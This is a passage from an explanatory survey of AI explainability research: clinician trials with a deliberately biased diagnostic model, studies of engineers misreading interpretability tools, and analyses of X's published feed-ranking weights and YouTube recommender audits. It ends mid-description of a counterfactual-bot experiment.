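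An account of the networks' internals might have answered the question about the wrist bones, but it could not have predicted the split between the departments, which had similar tools. The tools have improved since 2019, and Knowable Magazine now describes radiology as medicine's hot spot for AI, with software that matches or exceeds physicians' performance. As a tool improves, ignoring it does more harm, but its remaining errors also become harder to anticipate.

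### A trial with a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation helps clinicians notice such errors. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read short descriptions (vignettes) of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

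The experiment had four parts.

1. Participants diagnosed two patients without any AI, which gave a baseline.
2. They diagnosed three patients with predictions from a standard model.
3. They diagnosed three more with predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically wrong.
4. They diagnosed a ninth patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague, as The Hospitalist recounts.

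Participants were randomly assigned to see the model's predictions with or without explanations. The biased model followed a crude rule, which in one version was to always give patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high likelihood of heart failure, according to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah. The explanations were heatmaps, the coloured overlays that attribution methods produce for scans. In an example published by Michigan Engineering, the overlay for a patient with pneumonia covers clinically relevant parts of the lung. If the colour fell somewhere irrelevant, a clinician might realise that the prediction was unsound.

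| Condition | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

The biased model harmed clinicians' performance far more than the standard model improved it, and heatmaps gave no reliable protection. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps could therefore have prevented well over half of the loss or made it slightly worse. They may still be of some use, but they cannot be relied on as the main safeguard, because clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse with the biased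 model than they had done alone.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Let *q* be the share of patients for whom the model is biased. Without heatmaps, the gains and losses cancel when

*2.9(1 − q) = 11.3q*

which gives *q* ≈ 0.20. With heatmaps, the same sum gives about 0.33. On these estimates, which are imprecise, a model that is biased for more than a fifth of patients would make unaided clinicians better off without it. An average would also hide who bears the harm. With the body-mass rule, it would fall on heavier patients, even in a hospital where accuracy rose overall.

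Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many of them may have had no reason to read a heatmap as a possible warning. Jabbour, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap shows where the model found something, but the viewer has to work out what it found. The breast radiologists had a similar problem with the marks on their mammograms.

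The participants took an online survey with no patient at risk, and their median age was 34. More experienced clinicians, or ones who had used the model for months, might have noticed patterns in its output. The researchers also thought that text explanations might work better than images.

### When explanations seem to help

Some trials do report a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found the improvement stated in its title, but included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a trial, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will also make them more accurate.

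A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, so that a clinician who rejects wrong advice is right. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the rate at which clinicians follow right advice, and *b* the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Then

*accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)*

Suppose 80% of the advice is right, and clinicians follow 80% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong. Their accuracy is 0.64 from following right advice plus 0.14 from rejecting wrong advice, or 78%. If a persuasive explanation raises the two rates to 90% and 80%, accuracy falls to 0.72 + 0.04, or 76%. A trial that used only correct advice would have measured only the first rate and reported an improvement of ten points. An explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad has to get them to follow more of the right advice without following much more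 of the wrong, or less of the wrong without following much less of the right. The researchers who ran the strep throat trial acknowledge this limit and recommend tests with different types of AI error.

Studies that separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction are less encouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with the prediction and a heatmap. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The three conditions came in a fixed order, so practice or a second look may have contributed to either increase.

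Another of the eight compared three kinds of explanation with 118 participants. Participants gave the highest ratings to counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. They understood these better, trusted them more and found them more satisfying than the other two kinds. However, the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust, though desirable when the model is right, raises *b* when the model is wrong.

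Researchers can also test whether the content of an explanation matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test in which researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons shown beside it, without telling the doctors. If doctors decide equally well with shuffled reasons, the real ones are not helping them. The test used only ten cases, so it is more useful as a design for larger trials than as evidence.

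### Experts who misread their own tools

Studies of data scientists and engineers make it unlikely that clinicians do badly with explanations only because they lack technical training.

Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two popular interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. One of the tools was SHAP, the attribution method mentioned earlier. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted them too much. Data scientists might use such charts to decide whether a model is ready for release.

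People may miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 lay participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some could see how the model calculated them. This explanation was completely faithful, since it was the model itself. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at anticipating its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the calculation were also worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

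### Engineers as authors of explanations

Someone also has to turn the output of these tools into something a patient or nurse can read, and in most companies it is a developer. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026) studied how well developers do this, using 194 graduate students on a software engineering and machine learning course. Most had some professional, internship or research experience, and 29% had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. Their assignment, designed to take about eight hours, was to explain an imaginary low-cost device that photographs the eye and screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They had to explain the device in general, for instance in a handbook, and then explain an individual result.

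In a first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a transparency policy. The policy was either a single sentence or a detailed list, and it stated one of two purposes or none. These differences had little effect. In a second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and knew that compliance would count towards their grade. They complied with more of its requirements, but only 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm, and only 20% stated which personal data the device had used.

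In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of individual results included an image with highlighted pixels or boxes, but nearly half did not explain what the highlighted areas meant. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of all solutions would probably be incomprehensible without expertise in machine learning. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. The policy asked for language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, and only four explanations of individual results met that standard. Stricter grading helped in one respect, as more students put the device in its clinical context, mainly in the general explanations.

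A few students did much better. One told the patient in plain words that the scan showed a serious condition, explained how it could affect their sight, and said they should see an eye specialist urgently. The clinicians whom the researchers consulted wanted less technical detail than even the best solutions contained. They preferred the result, the next step and a number to call. Some would rather have left out the highlighted image.

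The students had no access to patients or clinicians, and their course had taught them the methods they used. In the second experiment, unlike the first, the students also knew who their readers were, so grading may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers, not patients or nurses, judged whether the explanations were comprehensible. Still, the students had recently been taught about explainability and had plenty of time, so a developer in a hurry would probably not do better without help. One student objected that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" rather than documentation, and an employer might well agree.

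### Faithful explanations that mislead

In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) list faults an explanation can have, with examples from credit scoring. An explanation is unfaithful if it cites an applicant's stable employment when the model never used that information. It is irrelevant if it lists every available factor, most of which made no difference in this applicant's case. Correcting one fault does not correct the other. The list of pixel values, for example, was useless to a patient even where it reported the calculation correctly.

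An explanation can also be true and still mislead a careful reader. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan with $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year for two years and applies again. But she is now 34, and the counterfactual was correct for a 32-year-old with $14,000. A complex model may treat a 34-year-old with the same savings differently.

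What she needed was a guarantee that the advice would hold under small changes. In simplified form, a counterfactual *x′* is stable if there are limits *l* and *u* on either side of it such that

*m(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u*

where *t* is the score needed for approval. If the limits for age run from 30 to 40, the applicant has time to save. Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should work out such limits and state them on a card in ordinary language. One of their cards, for a model trained on German credit data, tells the applicant that a change of job could invalidate the advice. The proposal moves the burden of interpretation from the applicant to the bank, which has the model and can do the mathematics. Whether applicants would make better choices with the card is a separate question, and answering it would take a trial with people.

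The same distinction applies to the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, where the heatmaps may have failed because they represented the biased model's reasoning poorly, or because they represented it well and clinicians still did not see the problem. A better algorithm would address the first failure, and better training or design the second, but we cannot tell from the accuracy figures alone which was needed. Mathematical results from Günther and colleagues lend some support to the first explanation, since they show that attributions for a single decision are informative only about sufficiently simple models.

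### Who should get the explanation

According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025), developers need explanations that are technically faithful and detailed so that they can find and repair faults, while doctors need explanations they can act on quickly. The paper lists methods that trace a network's internal circuits as suitable for developers only. The evidence from clinicians therefore counts against giving them heatmaps as a safety measure, but it is much weaker evidence about what interpretability can do for developers. Developers would also have to show that it benefits them, a standard that some interpretability researchers now apply to their own field.

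Developers should be able to find a fault like the body-mass rule before a hospital buys the model. They could compare the model's errors for heavier and lighter patients, which requires no explanation, and then use interpretability tools to look for the cause. A clinician who sees one patient at a time is much less likely to notice the pattern.

*Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical defence of transparency in healthcare, argues that doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can weigh it against their own judgement and so improve their practice. The chest radiologists' experience partly supports this. They weighed the tool's results against their own and often changed their minds, but the tool gave no reasons, so they relied on the scan for theirs. For a task like theirs, time and good independent evidence may help more than an explanation.

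The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar call for a clear separation between the work of AI systems and that of radiologists, which would reduce the need for such weighing. Their editorial is described in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Rajpurkar describes the present arrangement as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separation would spare breast radiologists from repeatedly dismissing the software's marks, but it would also remove the second opinion that the chest radiologists valued. For any case left entirely to the software, someone would need to have found its biases beforehand.

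## X's feed: published code and a field experiment

The social network X, called Twitter until July 2023, opens on a feed named "For you", whose posts are selected and ordered by software for each user. In 2023 users could switch to a "Following" feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The explanation tools in the previous section were meant to help people who could not inspect a model, but X published much of the ranking software itself, in March 2023 and in several releases during 2026. In the summer of 2023, four academics independent of the company ran an experiment on nearly 5,000 X users. With both the code and the experiment, we can compare what readers learned from the software with how the feed affected people.

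### The formula of 2023

Twitter put part of its recommendation code on the public site GitHub on 31 March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who analysed it for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recognised a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most large platforms use. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Trained models then estimate how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. A formula combines the estimates:

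*score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is a weight the company chose. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The sum has the same form as Virginia's risk score, but its inputs are predicted probabilities, which nobody can check by hand the way a clerk could check whether a defendant was under 30.

According to Narayanan, no major platform had published such a formula before. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) counts a retweet as two likes and a reply as 27 retweets, whereas the weights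 above would make a reply worth 13.5 retweets. The company changed the file once soon after the release, which may explain the difference.

The table uses these weights to rank two invented posts for one invented viewer. One is a friend's holiday photo and the other is an angry complaint about a local politician.

| Predicted action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Complaint: probability | Complaint: points |
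|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 0.5% | 0.375 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| Total | | | 0.331 | | 0.786 |

The complaint ranks first because arguments attract replies, even though the viewer is four times as likely to like the photo. But the result is sensitive to small changes. If the chance of negative feedback on the complaint rose from 0.5% to 1.2%, the photo would rank above it. Narayanan thought the large negative weight was good for users, because they could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they did not want.

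### What the code left out

Nobody outside the company could have filled in that table for a real user. Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them, since releasing either would have violated users' privacy. It published code for training such models and suggested using simulated data. It also left out the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts. The company adjusted the weights often and stored them outside the code, so it had to publish them separately.

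The code did show that paying subscribers got a boost. According to Messing, their posts' scores were doubled for people who did not follow them and quadrupled for people who did. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two or four times the audience. In the example above, doubling the photo's score to 0.662 would leave it behind the complaint, while quadrupling it would put it first. The gain in reach depends on which other posts compete for each viewer's feed and on how viewers respond, so only Twitter could have measured it.

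Some readers also misread the published code. Early reports claimed that Twitter was pushing down posts about Ukraine, but Messing traced the relevant code to Spaces, the company's live audio product. Others found labels for posts by Elon Musk, who had bought the company in 2022, and for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Messing understood these labels as a way to measure how new features affected those accounts, and they do not show that the ranking favoured either party. Twitter soon deleted the code for the labels. It had also recently raised the price of bulk data to about $500,000 a year, so most researchers could not check the code against what users were seeing.

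Narayanan thought outsiders needed three things to understand a feed's effects: its configuration, including the weights; the trained models; and the feedback between users and the algorithm. A company can publish the configuration. Publishing the trained models raises privacy problems, and understanding the feedback takes research and experiments, whatever the company publishes.

### A redacted release and a fuller one

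X released a new version of its feed's code on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised another release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). The new system ranked posts with a neural network adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the release "redacted". X had left out the weights "for security reasons", although it had published them in 2023, and it provided no information about the training data. Users still posted long threads of advice on reaching a larger audience, but Thickstun thought the release could not support such advice.

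Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, told Engadget that he could not reproduce the algorithm because the trained model was missing. The 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, so he overstated the contrast with the new system when he described the old one as adding up actual likes and shares. Thickstun argues more persuasively that as neural networks do more of the work, even the company's own engineers learn less from reading the surrounding code.

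Later releases addressed part of this criticism. In May, X (2026) described a version that outsiders could run from beginning to end. A much larger release followed on 13 August. It contained the working weights, many of the filters, and the code that X uses to train and run its ranking model, Phoenix, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X said outside researchers had trained and run Phoenix before publication.

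X no longer hides its weights, but the data it supplied for experiments is synthetic, and a model trained on that data will not have learned what X's users do. Narayanan argued in 2023 that training data matters more than code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets. X also withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to avoid helping spammers, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Without an outside check, readers also have to take X's word that it runs what it publishes. In July, Musk promised to let outside reviewers check this, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported.

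The August weights differed from those of 2023. A reply now counted for 5, a click on "not interested" for −43.2 and a report for −234. The largest positive weight Antipov lists, 20, was for copying a post's link. With the probabilities in the table, these weights give the photo a score of 0.127 and the complaint 0.082, reversing their 2023 order. The new scores omit replies that the author engages with, which are not on Antipov's list, but the complaint would have won in 2023 even without them. The viewer and the posts are the same in both calculations, so an analysis of the old formula would give the wrong order for the new one.

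People also misread the new weights. They divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and repeated that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the possibility of a report on average subtracts less than half of what the possibility of a like adds (468/1,000 = 0.47).

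### Seven weeks on another feed

A few months after Twitter published the first formula, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested how the feed affected its users (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They did not need the company's cooperation because anyone could choose between the two feeds. They did need real users, since test accounts have no opinions that could change, so they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. They asked which feed each person already used, then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 of them completed.

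About three quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed, the default, and a quarter on the chronological one. The design therefore contains two experiments. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

*outcome = a + b₁·on + b₂·off + b₃·algorithmic start + controls*

where *on* is 1 for people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, and *off* is 1 for people who moved the other way. The term *b₃* allows the two starting groups to differ from the outset. As a result, *b₁* compares people who switched the algorithm on only with others who began on the chronological feed and stayed there, and *b₂* does the same for people who switched it off.

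| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Effect of switching on, in points | Effect of switching off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Expressed a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
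| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither change detectably affected which party people identified with, or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shift in opinions on particular issues and events came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

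A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that each of several hundred participants would see in each feed, chronological and algorithmic, and a language model labelled the posts. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones, while political activists wrote 21.5% and 27.3%.

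For Republicans and independents, whose opinions moved most, the conservative share of political posts was only slightly higher on the algorithmic feed, at 54.2% compared with 52.4%. That difference alone is unlikely to explain the change in opinion. Activists may persuade better than news organisations, but the experiment did not vary exposure to the two separately.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

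Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's effect on people's opinions persists after it is turned off because the algorithm also changes whom people follow. A user sees an activist's post in the algorithmic feed, follows the activist, and keeps seeing the activist's posts in the chronological feed.

The researchers compared the accounts that 2,387 participants in the field experiment followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed, but the number of liberal accounts they followed was no higher. People who had switched it off followed much the same accounts as those who had kept it on.

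The researchers also compared participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. A chronological feed depends on the accounts a person follows, so any difference must come from new follows and not from the ranking. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. The same comparison before the experiment showed no difference. Only 599 people supplied their feeds at the end, so this evidence is suggestive, but it is close to a direct observation of the proposed mechanism.

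In the notation introduced earlier, the follow list is part of the input *x*. Switching the algorithm off replaces the model *m* with a rule that shows the newest posts first, but it does not change the list, which the algorithm helped to shape. Someone with complete access to the ranker and to X's data could have found that the ranker favoured activists over news organisations. The formula published in August 2026 includes a weight of 4 for the predicted chance that a viewer will follow a post's author. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a viewer does not follow by 0.75, so following an account raises the scores of its later posts for that viewer.

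None of this predicts how a person's opinions will change after weeks of reading those accounts. A description of the ranker also cannot explain why opinions stay the same after it is switched off, because it is no longer choosing what people see. The experiment cannot explain why conservative posts ranked higher. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), regards the political shift as a by-product of ranking for engagement when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. A deliberate preference by the company for such posts could have produced the same survey results. Researchers would have to examine the ranker and its training data to choose between these explanations.

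### The earlier null result at Meta

Before this experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved users of Facebook and Instagram from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The political content these users saw changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

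The Meta study tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, Facebook's algorithm had already shifted users' opinions before the study removed it. Whether it had remains unknown, because nobody in the study switched it on for the first time. Facebook and X also differ in their owners, their users and how much political content they carry.

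The averages on X are consistent with a lasting effect that builds up within weeks. People who started on the algorithmic feed and stayed there scored 43.3% on Republican priorities, 23.4% on the Trump investigations and 41.0% on Zelensky. After seven weeks, people who had switched to that feed had moved most or all of the way to these levels, and slightly past them on the Trump investigations. The match could be a coincidence, because the two groups also differ in other respects.

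Studies in which people quit a platform offer another comparison, because quitting removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. In one study, quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, quitting during the 2020 election lowered support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These findings fit an explanation based on follow lists, but quitting also removes friends, groups and advertisements.

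### How much weight the result can bear

All the political effects come from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, a minority who had actively chosen it. They were slightly older than the rest, more likely to have a college education and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the data to match the two starting groups on such characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But people who chose to avoid the algorithm may react to it differently for reasons no survey recorded, such as a stronger wish for control. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

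The larger group provides good evidence that switching off does not simply reverse the effect of switching on. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching off moved them by 0.02, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off fully reversed the effect, the result would be about −0.12, far outside that range.

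The main results have p-values of about 0.02. If the feeds had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear in about one experiment in 50. Testing many outcomes makes a low p-value more likely to appear by chance. With six unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.025 is about 14%. The combined index partly addresses this problem because it is a single test, and its p-value is 0.004. The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their direction. The confidence interval for Republican priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly double the estimate. An independent replication would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

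Compliance and dropout are smaller worries. In the second survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. People paid to comply may exaggerate, but the browser extension showed that 89% of those who installed it were on the correct feed. Having some people on the wrong feed would normally make the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller. Participants who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers recalculated the effects under unfavourable assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropout did not explain them.

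The age of the algorithm matters more to anyone asking about X today. The experiment ended in September 2023, almost a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since replaced the ranking system. The effect may now be larger, smaller or different in kind. An earlier study found that Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content, so that tendency did not begin with Musk, but it may not have survived the change of system. We also can't infer much from regular American users about occasional users or other countries, where other voices may attract the most engagement.

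### Reordering the hostile posts

Comparing two whole feeds cannot show which difference between them causes an effect, because many things change at once. On X, people who switched feeds saw more posts from activists, fewer news reports, more entertainment and more popular posts. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues isolated one factor by building a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down X's algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that this changed affective polarisation.

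The method resembles activation patching, except that the researchers changed the output *y* before the user saw it, so they did not need to know how X had produced it. They could also test a ranking that X had never used, which they could not have done by comparing X's own two feeds.

Switching between X's own feeds had not changed affective polarisation. This is compatible with the extension's result because the extension targeted hostile posts directly, while switching feeds changed many other things too, some of which may have had opposing effects. The feed-switching experiment is better evidence of what X's feed did in 2023 than the extension experiment, which is more useful for judging what a redesigned feed could do.

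A redesign of this kind might also suit users better. A Stanford-led study described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. The 2023 formula could produce this error, since it gave angry and friendly replies the same 13.5 points.

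## YouTube recommendations: test accounts and real viewers

X has published much of its ranking software, but YouTube has described its recommendation system only in general terms, without enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it. Recommendations appear on the homepage and in a sidebar beside each video. If the viewer does nothing, the first video in the sidebar plays next. YouTube has said that recommendations account for about 70% of viewing time.

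In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube's recommender might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Other critics described "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead a viewer to increasingly extreme videos. YouTube changed the system in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" material and claimed that people then watched much less of it through recommendations. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) concluded that the recommender can lead viewers to problematic content. That leaves open how often it does so and whether viewers would have found the same videos anyway. Three large studies with different methods gave different answers.

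### How an audit with test accounts works

Auditors use test accounts, often called sock puppets, to control exactly what a supposed viewer has watched. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 of them in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each was an automated web browser that was not logged in to Google. Logging in was unnecessary because YouTube can also personalise recommendations through cookies. The audit had four steps.

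1. The researchers estimated each video's political slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter.
2. They assigned each test account one of five political leanings and had it watch 100 random videos of that slant, for 30 seconds each.
3. They recorded the videos that YouTube then recommended on the account's homepage.
4. They started a randomly chosen video and had the account follow the up-next recommendation 20 times in a row.

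For the first step, they counted how many well-known figures of the left (*L*) and right (*R*) the people sharing a video followed:

*slant = (R − L) / (R + L)*

If those people follow 18 figures on the right and 6 on the left, the slant is (18 − 6)/24, or 0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and the researchers called videos "very right" from 0.6 upwards and "very left" below −0.6.

The homepage reflected the training. The top recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right accounts and a very-left video for 58.0% of very-left ones. Among the top eight recommendations, these shares fell to 48.0% and 33.6%.

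Following the up-next trail did little to make the videos more extreme. The average slant of the very-right videos shown to very-right accounts moved from 0.77 to 0.79, and that of the very-left videos shown to very-left accounts moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Very-right accounts were shown 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start, but the increase after one step was about 70%.

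More worryingly, some recommendations came from channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such channel along the trail. Small chances add up over many recommendations. If each of 20 recommendations had an independent 2% chance of coming from a listed channel, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The lists cover white nationalist and QAnon channels but also include categories for socialists and religious conservatives, so not all of these encounters were with extremists.

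An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The journal article dropped that conclusion. It described the shifts as too small to matter much, though the earlier version had reported slightly larger ones, such as 0.78 to 0.83 on the right.

In the notation introduced earlier, the auditors chose the input *x* themselves. Their accounts watched only political videos of one slant and then accepted every recommendation. The audit is good evidence of what YouTube recommended to accounts with that history, but it cannot show how many people have such a history or which recommendations they would click. It could overstate or understate the danger, depending on whether viewers usually skip the conspiracy videos or seek them out.

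### What 1,181 people watched

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used records of real viewing instead. The researchers recruited 1,181 Americans through YouGov who agreed to install a browser extension, and collected data from July to December 2020. The extension saved a copy of every YouTube video page participants opened, so the researchers could see both what YouTube recommended and what people watched.

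The researchers used lists by academics, a journalist and the Anti-Defamation League to identify 290 extremist channels. They also identified 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent of these.

Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 15% watched something from an alternative one. Eighty percent of the time spent on extremist channels came from 0.6% of participants. People who had expressed hostility towards women in a 2018 survey watched far more of both kinds of channel than other participants.

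About 85% of views of extremist videos came from people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Nearly 47% of visits to extremist videos came directly from a page outside YouTube, compared with about 42% of visits to mainstream news videos, so external links distinguish extremist channels less than the paper's title suggests. The kind of site mattered more, since 9.3% of views of extremist videos followed a visit to a fringe social network such as Gab or 4chan.

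Chen and colleagues also gave "rabbit hole" a precise meaning. A view had to satisfy four conditions, which they applied one after another.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| This channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
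| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way, but 1% of 100 million viewers would be a million people.

The last two conditions treat a subscription as the viewer's own choice. But on X, the feed algorithm influenced whom people followed. If YouTube's recommender had led someone to subscribe to an extremist channel, this count would leave out everything that person watched there afterwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some viewers may have been drawn in before the 2019 changes, and they call their figures a lower bound.

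The sample probably underrepresented regular viewers of the listed channels. Most of those channels are on the far right, but even after weighting, only 19% of the people who installed the extension had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 33% in the full survey. The extension also did not record what people watched on their phones.

### Bots that copy a viewer and then stop

Neither study shows what the same viewer would have watched if the recommender had chosen the videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to find out, reported in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 real viewing histories from a Nielsen panel of almost 88,000 Americans, recorded on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. Far-right news dominated 93 of the selected histories. Histories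 of this kind made up about 1% of the total, so a random sample would have contained very few.

For each history, the experiment ran as follows.

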